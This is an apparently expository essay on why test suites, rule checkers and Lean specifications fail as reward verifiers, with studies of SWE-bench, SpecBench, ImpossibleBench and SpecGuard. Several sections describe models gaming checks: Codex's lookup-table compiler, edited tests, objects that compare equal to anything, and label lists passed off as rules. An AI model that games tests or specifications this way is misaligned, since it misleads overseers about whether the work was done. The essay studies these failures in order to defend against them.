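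The developer who fixed the problem happened to put some of the work in a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the report. The test file begins by importing that function. If a model makes the diagrams show type hints but gives its function another name, or writes no separate function, Python stops at the import with an error. The model then fails before the tests examine any diagram.

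Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behaviour that the description doesn't request. In sympy, a library for symbolic mathematics, the function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers $x$ for which $x^n$ leaves the same remainder as $a$ when divided by $p$. A user noticed that when $a$ is a multiple of $p$, the function missed the root $x = 0$, for which $x^n$ and $a$ both leave remainder zero. The task description contains only this complaint. The developer's patch also settled two other complaints about the function, and its notes list support for values of $p$ that aren't prime. The tests cover all three complaints. OpenAI found that models often added the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two repairs.

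The two flaws need different repairs. The pylint test should check the diagram, not the function names. The sympy tests may be good tests of a larger task, so the designer can either remove the extra ones or tell the model about the extra work. OpenAI later changed its terms to reflect this difference, and now calls narrow tests "overly strict tests" and puts wide tests under "underspecified prompts".

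A policy can also pass such tests because it has memorised the reference. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks its reviewers had judged almost impossible. One task came from the web framework Django, and its tests required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. All the frontier models OpenAI tested could reproduce some reference patches or exact details of task descriptions. A test that requires an arbitrary detail favours a model that has seen the original patch over one that solves the problem independently.

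### Measuring how far the tests exceed the request

Expert audits are expensive, so Aggarwal and Hu (2026) tried to automate this one in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*. They have two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read the task description and the tests. Each model judges whether the tests would pass every correct fix that competent developers might reasonably write if they knew the project but hadn't seen the tests or the original patch. The models answer on a scale from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means the tests require one visible choice among several valid ones, such as the exact wording of an error message. A score of 4 means the tests depend on how the programmer wrote the fix, as the pylint tests do. The method flags a task only if both models give it at least 3.

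One of the flagged tasks concerns a Django form element for choosing a date, which crashed if a request contained an enormous year. The only change requested in the bug report is that it stop crashing, but the test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". For other invalid dates, the existing code returns the values the user submitted, so a developer might sensibly do the same here, which would fail the test.

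Aggarwal and Hu validated the method on tasks with known answers, taken from earlier audits and the records of coding agents. On 206 tasks held out while developing the instructions, the two models flagged 89% of those with overspecified tests and 4% of those without. The models then flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark. The thirty best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of its flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

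Another possible cause of that gap is that hard tasks may have more complicated tests. So Aggarwal and Hu collected 2,186 failed patches that had broken nothing else in the project, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen the tests where they required details the task descriptions left open. A loosened test had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference solution, and patches that had originally solved the task still had to pass. Of the failed patches, 61% passed the loosened tests.

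Loosening any test lets more patches pass. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of those tasks the patches they inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. When the model was free to leave the unflagged tests alone, it changed none of them. The same instructions led to a 49% pass rate on flagged tasks. This comparison is good evidence that the original tests rejected many sound patches, but it doesn't establish how many. One loosened test accepted any absolute path that named pylint, so a wrong path such as `/tmp/pylint` would pass. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the gain in scores, between 33 and 60 extra tasks out of 500 for each system, as an upper bound.

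SWE-Bench Pro shows that longer instructions reduce the problem but don't remove it. Its task descriptions state many of the names, signatures and messages that the tests rely on. OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but by July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The faults included tests that passed incomplete fixes and tests that rejected good ones.

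Two groups have since revised the benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu describe the first revision, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, which collected 119 tasks with publicly reported problems and changed 102 of them. Of those, 75 were changed because a narrow test required particular strings, types, orderings or boundary behaviour that the description had left open. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed all 731 tasks, repaired 391, discarded 89 and released the remaining 642. Its repairs also cover weak tests, instructions that leak the tests and software environment faults, so the 391 repairs don't mean that most tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions.

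### One reference, two sensible readings

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, use reference patches to find wrong programs that existing tests accept. Their method depends on keeping apart what the prompt asks for and what the reference happens to do. Let $B(T)$ be the behaviour that the tests check, $B(P)$ the behaviour that the prompt requires, and $B(G)$ the behaviour of the reference. In a well-made task,

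$$B(T) \subseteq B(P) \subseteq B(G)$$

The tests check some of what the prompt requires. The reference does everything the prompt requires, along with other things its author was free to choose. Narrow and wide tests violate the first inclusion because they check behaviour outside $B(P)$.

A designer who writes new tests from the prompt alone may get some expected results wrong, but tests written from the reference may penalise any departure from its author's choices. The second risk is considerable. Yao and colleagues cite an earlier tool, PatchDiff, which looks for inputs on which a model's patch and the reference behave differently. Reviewers could confirm that the model was wrong in only 28.6% of the differing patches they examined, and they couldn't settle most of the rest either way.

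TestJack therefore bases each test on a requirement in the prompt and uses the reference only to check the test. An agent lists the requirements, looks for one that a patch may violate, and writes a test for it. If the reference fails the test, the method discards it. If the reference passes and the patch fails, a second agent decides, from the prompt alone, whether the task requires what the test checks. Across five benchmarks, TestJack refuted 34.4% of 4,487 patches that had passed the official tests, so those tests were often too weak as well.

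Requirements that the prompt only implies are harder to handle. TestJack treats such a requirement as ambiguous if most of the models that passed the official tests don't implement it, and then doesn't penalize any patch for failing to meet it. By this rule, 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark whose designers wrote every task from scratch, have underspecified prompts.

One of the 29 concerns a scrolling log window. The program must keep a flag for whether the window is following the end of the log. Suppose the log is empty and automatic scrolling is off. The flag could reasonably be true, because the window is at the end of the log, or false, because the window won't move when new lines arrive. The prompt describes only what happens when automatic scrolling is on. The reference returns false, but all 30 patches that Yao and colleagues examined return true.

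Another task involves a monitoring program that declares a service recovered after a set number of successful checks in a row. With that number set to two, the second success triggers a recovery report, which includes a count of consecutive successes. The reference solution resets the counter just before it writes the report, so the reported count is 0. All seven patches report 2, the number of successes that triggered the recovery. The prompt specifies when a different counter resets, but not when this one does.

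The official tests check neither detail, so all 37 patches passed. A designer who tightened the tests to match the reference's behaviour would have rejected all of them and mistaken a gap in the prompt for a fault in the models. Yao and colleagues suggest adding a sentence and an example to each prompt to state the arbitrary choice as a requirement. Their rule for spotting these gaps is imperfect, because models can misread a prompt in the same way, or may recognise an implied requirement but skip it because they have learned that it isn't tested.

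### When one reference is enough

A reference solution is most reliable as a check on the verifier. If the verifier rejects the reference, one of the two contains an error. Sometimes it is the reference, and Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. A reference can also be incomplete. If it lacks something the prompt requires, TestJack will discard a valid test for that requirement because the reference fails it.

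A verifier that accepts the reference solution may still reject other good solutions. To check, a designer needs at least one good solution that differs substantially from the reference. Aggarwal and Hu applied this idea when choosing their examples of sound tests. At least 90% of the leading systems had to solve the task, and their patches could share, on average, no more than half of their changed lines. Even so, the study's judges flagged four of the 94 supposedly sound tasks in the final validation, including one whose tests required a de-duplicated list to be in a fixed order. Nearly all the leading systems had passed that task, so the order is easy to guess, which is reassuring for a benchmark. But a program that returned another order might still have done what the user asked.

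The shop's customer list raises the same issue, and here the designer can solve it by changing the comparison. If the shop doesn't care about order, the verifier can sort the returned list and the reference list before comparing them. Comparing them as sets would be a mistake, because a set ignores repeated members. The shop's original list, with Ana on it twice, would then match the reference, so a program that removed no duplicates would earn full reward.

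## How far do examples and tests pin down the task?

Comparing one returned customer list with the right one checks only one case. The shop wants a program that works on every list, so the verifier needs many cases, each with an input and the correct output. A test suite is a collection of these cases, and so are the worked examples in a prompt. Neither contains a rule, so the policy has to infer one from the cases it sees and whatever else it knows.

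Many different rules can fit the same set of examples or tests. A program that reads four bits and answers yes or no has $2^4 = 16$ possible inputs. A rule assigns one of the two answers to each input, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. If ten tests fix the answers to ten of the inputs, six answers remain open, and $2^6 = 64$ different rules pass every test. On any untested input, 32 of those rules answer yes and 32 answer no, so the tests alone give no reason to expect one answer over the other.

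*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning*, concludes that a learner with no prior assumptions has no rational basis for classifying a case it hasn't seen. One rule that always fits the examples is a list of the positive ones, which accepts those inputs and rejects all others. More examples may rule out that list, but a longer list will fit them. The lookup table from the customer-list task is a rule of this kind.

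Assumptions make it possible to learn from a few examples. The chapter's example is a person who enjoys a water sport on some days and not others. Six attributes, such as sky and wind, distinguish 96 kinds of day. If any rule were allowed, a learner would have to ask about all 96. If the rule must be a simple combination of requirements, such as "sunny and warm", only 973 rules are possible, and ten questions could be enough if each one splits the remaining rules about evenly. But the assumption may be false. None of the 973 rules fits a person who goes out on sunny days and cloudy days but not on rainy ones, with everything else the same.

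When asked to "remove duplicate customers", a language model is already far more likely to write an ordinary program than a strange one, which is why a handful of tests often works. But the reward depends only on whether a program passes the tests, so it reinforces a lookup table that passes as much as a general program.

### One more test for the customer list

Suppose the shop's verifier has one test, which a program passes if it turns the list Ana, Ana, Ben into Ana, Ben. The designer then adds a second test, which requires turning Cleo, Ana, Ben, Ana into Cleo, Ana, Ben. The table shows what four programs return.

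| Program | Ana, Ana, Ben | Cleo, Ana, Ben, Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first copy of each name | Ana, Ben | Cleo, Ana, Ben |
| Keeps the last copy of each name | Ana, Ben | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Removes repeats and sorts the names | Ana, Ben | Ana, Ben, Cleo |
| Removes a repeat only if it directly follows its twin | Ana, Ben | Cleo, Ana, Ben, Ana |

All four programs pass the first test, but only the one that keeps the first copy passes the second. The second test catches a real bug in the last program, which leaves Ana on the list twice. It also rejects the two programs that remove every duplicate but return the list in a different order. A designer who added the test to catch the bug may not notice that it also requires a particular order, which is how a test suite becomes too narrow. The sorted comparison described earlier would still catch the bug and accept the other three programs.

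### A rule or a list of labels

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a list of examples can be mistaken for a rule. Each problem describes some trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels. In the simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The model is meant to give a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." It can also answer that train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, which reproduces the labels without explaining them.

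The usual check, called extensional, tests only whether the answer implies that every eastbound train is eastbound and doesn't imply this of any westbound train. This is a sensible way to check rules, because comparing text would reject a correct rule that had its conditions in a different order or used different variable names. But the check also accepts the list of labels, which contains no rule.

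Helff and colleagues therefore check each answer a second time on a disguised copy of the problem. Let $T$ be the original problem and $\Phi$ a renaming that gives every train and car a new name of its own but leaves colours and other properties alone. Applying it to the whole problem produces $T^{\Phi}$. For an answer $H$, they define

$$H \text{ is a shortcut} \iff H \text{ passes on } T \text{ and fails on } T^{\Phi}$$

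The red-car rule passes both times, but the list fails the second time because the renamed problem contains no train 0. The model answers only once, and the check also works on commercial models because it doesn't need access to their parameters or reasoning.

Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others had the form of a rule. For example, one from GPT-5 said that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars. Helff and colleagues see the rule form as a possible sign of concealment, but the instructions asked for a rule, so the model may only have been following the required form.

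Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 problems at 20 levels of difficulty. GPT-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (83 in the breakdown by difficulty). Across all models, about 40 shortcuts came from the ten easier levels and about 460 from the ten harder ones, though one small model, GPT-5-nano, produced 368 of them. GPT-5 produced four. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models produced none. They class these models as trained without RLVR, though this is a presumption for OpenAI's models.

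These patterns look less regular in AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which applies the same check to more models. The table gives its results for three models at three levels of effort. GPT-OSS 120B is an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Model | Effort | Correct rules | Shortcuts in 1,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | Low | 54.8% | 0 |
| | Medium | 67.8% | 32 |
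| | High | 79.5% | 83 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Low | 37.8% | 70 |
| | Medium | 47% | 368 |
| | High | 51% | 325 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low | 44.2% | 4 |
| | Medium | 55% | 57 |
| | High | 67.5% | 11 |

More effort made all three models better at finding real rules. Shortcuts rose steadily with effort only for GPT-5 Mini, while the other two models' shortcuts peaked at medium effort. Several capable reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7, gave no shortcuts, while o3 Mini gave 140. Developers usually train such models with RLVR, so RLVR alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The particular verifiers may matter more, but outsiders rarely know which ones a company used.

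A controlled training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, whose training recipe is public, on the train problems for about 500 steps. The runs differed only in the verifier. The first rewarded answers that passed on the original names, and the second rewarded answers that passed after renaming. In the first run, scores on the original and renamed problems rose together until about step 250. The score on the original names then kept climbing while the other levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end, out of a maximum reward of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed close to zero throughout. The experiment shows that an extensional check can lead a model to learn shortcuts, but it covers only one modest model and one run per verifier, so it doesn't show how often this happens in larger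 training runs.

### What a renaming check assumes

These results all come from one family of logic problems, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether they extend to other kinds of reasoning. Using the check on other tasks requires some knowledge of those tasks. It works on trains because the designer knows that a train's direction doesn't depend on its name but may depend on the colour of its cars. If the designer had renamed the colours too, the red-car rule would have failed. And if the trains were numbered and the even-numbered ones went east, the check would have rejected the right answer after the trains were renamed.

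Software testers call this approach metamorphic testing. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the result, then checks that the program's result shows that effect. Xin's audit of answer checkers used the same technique, and it also required someone to decide first which forms of an answer were equivalent.

The designer could replace Ana with Zoe throughout the customer list. A program that keeps first copies would turn Cleo, Zoe, Ben, Zoe into Cleo, Zoe, Ben, which is its old result with the new name. A lookup table would not recognise the new list. The sorting program would move Zoe from first place to last, so it would fail if the verifier compared the lists in order and pass if it ignored order. The designer therefore still has to decide whether order matters before using this check. Renaming would also mislead if the shop counted "Ana" and "ana" as one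 customer but would not count their replacements as one.

Passing the renaming check doesn't prove that a program is right, either. A program that returns an empty list still returns one when the customers are renamed. On the train problems, a long answer that identified each eastbound train by a full description of its cars would also pass, although it would effectively just list those trains. Renaming only detects reliance on names, so the verifier would have to test a rule on new trains to find out whether it extends to them.

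### Held-out tests that combine features

A held-out test is one that the policy cannot see while it works. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to measure how far success on visible tests carries over to ordinary use. The benchmark has 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser, with a reference program of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel, with one of about 110,000 lines. A coding agent gets a written specification and visible tests that each exercise one feature. The held-out tests combine those features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test might run a single query that does all three.

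If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{held-out}}$ are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}}$$

The specification states that users will combine the features, and the reference program passes both sets of tests, so Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking. Their search program repeatedly prompts the agent for new versions, guided by the visible score. This favours versions that pass, much as RLVR does, although they train no models.

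Agents of every kind scored close to full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Weaker models had larger gaps between the two scores. The gaps also grew with task size, from a maximum of 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines to 100 points on tasks over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, a tenfold increase in code size added about 27 points to the gap, although size predicted the gap only roughly ($R^2 = 0.21$).

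The clearest case of cheating came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program selected the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

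Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Its grouping code, for instance, couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The lookup table is off-task, while the database is an honest attempt that falls short. Both have a large gap between visible and held-out scores, so calling every such gap reward hacking overstates the amount of cheating. Zhao and colleagues also cite *EvilGenie*'s finding that judges detect reward hacking better than held-out tests do.

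One possible remedy is to show the agent tests that combine features. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. (That task has only eleven held-out tests, so each is worth about nine points.) The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Extra tests seem to help more when the agent could already combine the features but had no reason to, and less when the combination is hard to build.

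Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap either. Zhao and colleagues append an earlier study in which agents tried to speed up GPU code. The visible score was the speed of one isolated component, and the held-out score was the speed of a full training run that used it. The gap between the two success rates grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. Some of that gap may not be due to cheating, since a component can become faster without speeding up the full run much.

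Even a large set of examples can leave out an entire kind of input. Claude's C Compiler is a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, using more than 900 test programs from an established suite. It passes the whole suite. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, and almost all the difference came from invalid programs. A C compiler should reject a program that calls a two-argument function with three arguments, but this one compiled it. The established suite contained only valid programs, so a compiler could pass it without rejecting invalid ones.

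Held-out tests give an independent measure only if nobody uses them to select outputs. If the search program had used the held-out score to choose between the two compilers, it would have picked the real one. But over many rounds, it would also have begun to favour programs that happened to suit those tests. The same applies to RLVR. Hidden tests can set the reward, and a policy that never sees their inputs will find it much harder to build a lookup table. The designer then needs further tests to measure how well training worked.

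### Finding the missing tests

The textbook advice is to choose a next example on which the surviving rules disagree. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 expert-screened software-repair tasks. A language model first writes new tests for each task, including tests for code that the reference patch affects but the existing tests never run. It then writes mutants, which are patches that resemble the reference and pass the original tests but contain a subtle fault. If a mutant also passes the new tests, the model writes another test that the reference passes and the mutant fails.

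One task involves a data format that marks missing values with the word "NO", which the program should accept in any mix of capitals and small letters. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed because the tests used only the first two spellings. Adding tests for code that had never run raised the number of tasks on which at least one previously accepted patch failed from 190 to 198, and using the mutants raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't check the right result.

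Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 leading systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%), and the average score fell by 14.6 percentage points. The top system dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and ended up in fifth place. The second-place system took the lead, even though its score fell from 77.4% to 65.4%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

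The fall in scores matters more than the changes in rank. All 30 systems changed rank, but their original scores lay within 8.4 points of each other, so small changes could reorder them. UTBoost, an earlier set of extra tests, rejected only 105 patches and still changed the ranks of 24 systems. The old and new rankings in the SWE-ABS study remained strongly correlated, at 0.82 on a scale where 1 means no change. With the stronger tests, scores also fell on 150 tasks from the harder SWE-Bench Pro, by 16.5 points on average.

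These figures depend on whether the rejected patches were really wrong. Aggarwal and Hu point out that one wrong patch that passes is enough to expose a weak test, but a patch that fails may be a correct solution that the test should have accepted. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the reference patch. One of these tasks was to fix a crash that occurred when the testing tool pytest tried to display certain values. The reference patch also happened to cut the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required that limit. Yu and colleagues corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before reporting their main results. With those tasks left out, the stronger tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

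Some of the remaining rejections are debatable too. In one Django task, the program had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but twenty-five other patches don't. They passed the original test because its password was already text, but they fail the new test, which supplies a number. Yu and colleagues count the missing conversion as an error, although the request, as they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords. A designer could reasonably consider the conversion either ordinary care or an extra requirement.

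Aggarwal and Hu found that the same benchmark's tests also reject good patches. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in an average score, but not in training, where each error gives the policy a wrong reward.

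## Does a formal specification settle what the task is?

Tests check a program on chosen inputs, whereas a formal specification, written in logic, covers all of them. For the customer list, a designer who doesn't care about order could require the following of a program $f$, for every list $L$ and every customer $c$:

$$f(L)\ \text{has no repeats} \quad\text{and}\quad c \in f(L) \iff c \in L$$

The three programmed checks described earlier (no repeats, nobody missing, nobody invented) tested the same requirement on one list at a time. A lookup table of the test cases can't meet the general requirement, because it gives wrong outputs for other lists.

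To earn the reward, the policy must supply a proof that its program meets the specification. Lean is a programming language in which people can write statements and proofs that a computer can check. Its kernel, a small core program, tests whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so no one has to trust whoever wrote the proof.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the designer had in mind. Compilation is a weaker test, because a statement compiles if its symbols are defined and their types match. Lean will even compile a statement with a placeholder where the proof should be.

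### One sentence, three theorems

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) illustrates the problem with the extreme-value theorem: "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum." A set of real numbers is compact if it is bounded and contains its limit points, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both ends included. The paper gives three Lean translations of the theorem for a function $f$ that is continuous on a set $K$ of real numbers, and all three compile.

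| Version | Condition on $K$ | Conclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Compact and not empty | Some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y) \le f(x)$ for every $y$ in $K$ | True, and the intended theorem |
| B | Compact | The same as A | False |
| C | Compact and not empty | For every $y$ in $K$, some $x$ in $K$ has $f(y) \le f(x)$ | True, but trivial |

Version A requires a single point $x$ where the function is at least as high as everywhere else in $K$. Version B fails on the empty set, which is compact but contains no points. Version C lets $x$ depend on $y$, so choosing $x = y$ proves it. Version C's conclusion holds even for $f(x) = x$ on the open interval from 0 to 1, where the function has no maximum.

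A verifier that rewarded any proved translation would reject B but accept both A and C. A policy would probably find C first, since its proof takes one step.

Version B is the more literal translation, because the English sentence doesn't include the condition that the set is nonempty. A mathematician takes that condition for granted, and version A makes it explicit. A faithful translation therefore has to include conditions that the author meant but didn't state.

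Mohammad and Sheikh also built a benchmark of correct and deliberately altered translations. With false alarms held at 3%, a test of whether Lean could prove the statement caught 41.2% of the altered ones, and a language-model judge caught 63.3%. Their own method caught 89.6% by comparing what a translation implies, and what implies it, with what a reader would expect of the original sentence.

Logically, such a comparison can't separate A from C. Both are theorems, and any two theorems imply each other, since a proof of C also proves "if A, then C" without using A. The method's success therefore depends on the prover failing to find many valid proofs within its 30-second limit.

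### How often a valid statement is the wrong one

Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured the gap on 227 statements from university textbooks. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, could request a draft from a specialised model, search Lean's mathematics library and read the compiler's error messages. It produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but translations that also satisfied two language-model judges for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed the judges, and a majority of the reviewers confirmed that 54 were wrong. These errors account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two rates.

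One of the wrong translations is of a textbook statement that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's library gives every matrix an inverse by convention, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the translation but does not contain the identity. One of the three human reviewers and one of the two judges gave this translation full marks.

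Compiler feedback increased the number of translations that compiled and widened the gap between compiling and satisfying the judges. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the error messages and no other tool, the number of compiling statements rose from 54 to 203. The number that also satisfied the judges rose from 45 to 127, so translations that compiled but failed the judges went from 9 to 76. The agent was only repairing its drafts until they compiled, but training a policy on compilation would also reward statements that compile, whether or not they satisfy the judges.

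Newer models make far fewer of these errors. With one attempt each, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, and GPT-5.2, the only judge, accepted 83.3% from each. Two other model-based checkers reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge. This review misses about one error in six and didn't cover accepted translations, so the models' overall error rate is unknown. Textbook theorems are also much more precise than a shop's request for a program.

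A proof checker can expose some bad translations without a judge. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, take problems with only one right answer, leave the answer blank in the formal statement, and try to prove the statement with different values filled in. If Lean accepts proofs for two different values, the statement can't be faithful to the problem. For example, one problem asks how many children can share 12 candies if each gets 4. The translation dropped the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12, so Lean accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

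The test flagged 6.1% of the statements written by three open-weight translation models and 1.8% of those written by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. These are minimum error rates, because a wrong statement may have exactly one wrong answer, and a prover may miss the second proof. In the main test of the open-weight models' statements, the provers found a proof for at least one value in only 46% of cases.

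An open answer slot also lets a policy restate the problem instead of solving it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a prover that is asked for all real $x$ with $x^2 = 4$ and can answer "the set of all $x$ with $x^2 = 4$". Lean accepts this because it is true. They prevent this by letting the prover propose new answers only if those answers are whole numbers or finite decimals.

Errors also arise when a verifier translates a policy's own reasoning into Lean and rewards the steps it can prove. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered correct reasoning steps to make them false and gave them to eight translation systems. The four systems fine-tuned for translation often turned the false steps into provable statements. One step involved a number $x$ with $3^x = 5$. When the researchers changed a 45 in the step to 51, a system called Kimina declared $x$ a natural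 number. No natural number satisfies that equation, so anything follows from it and the false step becomes provable. Among the fine-tuned systems, those that best preserved correct steps also hid the most errors. General-purpose models hid errors much less often.

### When the policy can edit the specification

To avoid a new translation for every output, a designer can write the specification once and give it to the policy. But the policy usually submits a file that contains both the specification and the program, so it can change either. On the customer list, it could easily delete the requirement that every customer still appears, and return an empty list. It could also add a condition that the input has no repeats, and return the input unchanged, or insert a line that makes the verifier assume the result is correct.

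Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, guard against all three. Their policies write programs and proofs for verifiers such as Dafny, which breaks a specification into proof obligations, the separate facts that a proof must establish. An audit recovers the specification from each submission and requires an exact match with the original. It also searches for axioms, unchecked assumptions and instructions to skip part of the program. Exact matching would also reject a harmless rewording, but this matters little because the policy never needs to change the specification.

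The reward combines the audit's result with partial credit for the share of obligations the submission proves. The designer fixes the list of obligations in advance, so the policy can't raise its share by adding easy ones.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Partial proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| Passes the verifier with a changed specification | −1 to 0 |
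| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it was supposed to prove | −2 or less |

This is a working example of the gate and score described at the start. An honest failure earns more than a dishonest success.

Training with this reward raised the share of new programs that a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model could verify from 66.1% to 93.5% on DafnyBench, a set of human-written tasks. On SWE-Proof, which is based on real software repairs, the share rose from 56.3% to 100%. When the model was trained with a reward of 1 for a complete, sound proof and 0 for anything else, it reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. Neither reward gives credit for dishonest proofs, so the difference in results comes from partial credit, and the results don't show how much the audit contributed.

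SWE-Proof also shows a gap between a proof and the real software. Its specifications describe a small model of the project, and a proof about that model can't show that a patch to the real code behaves the same way. When Ma and colleagues asked the agent for both a proved model and a patch, its best rate of complete proofs was 88.1%, while at best 72.5% of its patches passed the project's hidden tests, up from 59.6% before training. Some of the failed patches may be correct, since the hidden tests come from SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes reject correct repairs.

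### Tasks that contradict themselves

Formal methods can also show that a task has no honest solution. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests of existing programming problems. In some, they changed one expected value, so that a test might require 5 where the description implies 4. In others, they kept the original test and added a contradictory copy. The researchers told models to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. The researchers therefore counted every pass as cheating.

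On tasks based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases with one altered value and in 54% of those with contradictory copies. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, or functions that track how many times a test has called them and return a different result on the second call. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated 81% of the time on similar tasks.

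Zhong and colleagues let models end an attempt by submitting a set phrase to request human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory copies fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Stricter instructions also cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on a set of shorter programming problems.

SpecGuard looks for the contradiction before any agent starts work. One language-model agent reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes an executable specification in Lean. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without judging them. A third connects the two, so that each test supplies the right input to the specification. Lean then checks whether any program $f$ could satisfy both sides. A certificate of conflict is a proof that none can:

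$$\neg\,\exists f:\ \text{Spec}(f) \wedge \text{Test}(f)$$

One task is to make the web framework Django print years with four digits. An altered test expects "001" for the year 1. The first agent writes the specification without seeing the tests, because it might otherwise copy their mistake. Its specification pads the year with zeros to four digits, which gives "0001". Lean computes this result and certifies that it conflicts with the test.

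Biyani and Dvijotham tested this on 349 altered SWE-bench tasks and measured false alarms on the unaltered versions. They compared the results with the majority verdict from five runs of a GPT-5.6 Sol judge that could read the code and run the tests. The figures are percentages of tasks.

| Method | Conflicts found | Certified by Lean | Conflicts declared fine | Inconclusive | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
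| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8 | 49.6 | 6.6 | 20.6 | 4.0 |
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 51.1 | 8.1 | 34.9 | 6.0 |
| Judge, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2 | none | 39.8 | 0.0 | 2.3 |

With the same model, the judge found slightly more conflicts than SpecGuard and raised fewer false alarms. SpecGuard's advantage is that it rarely marks a contradictory task as sound, because it can return no verdict instead. A designer who let every inconclusive task through would miss 43.0% of the conflicts, more than the judge misses. Holding them all back would catch about 92% of the conflicts but also withhold about 24% of the sound tasks.

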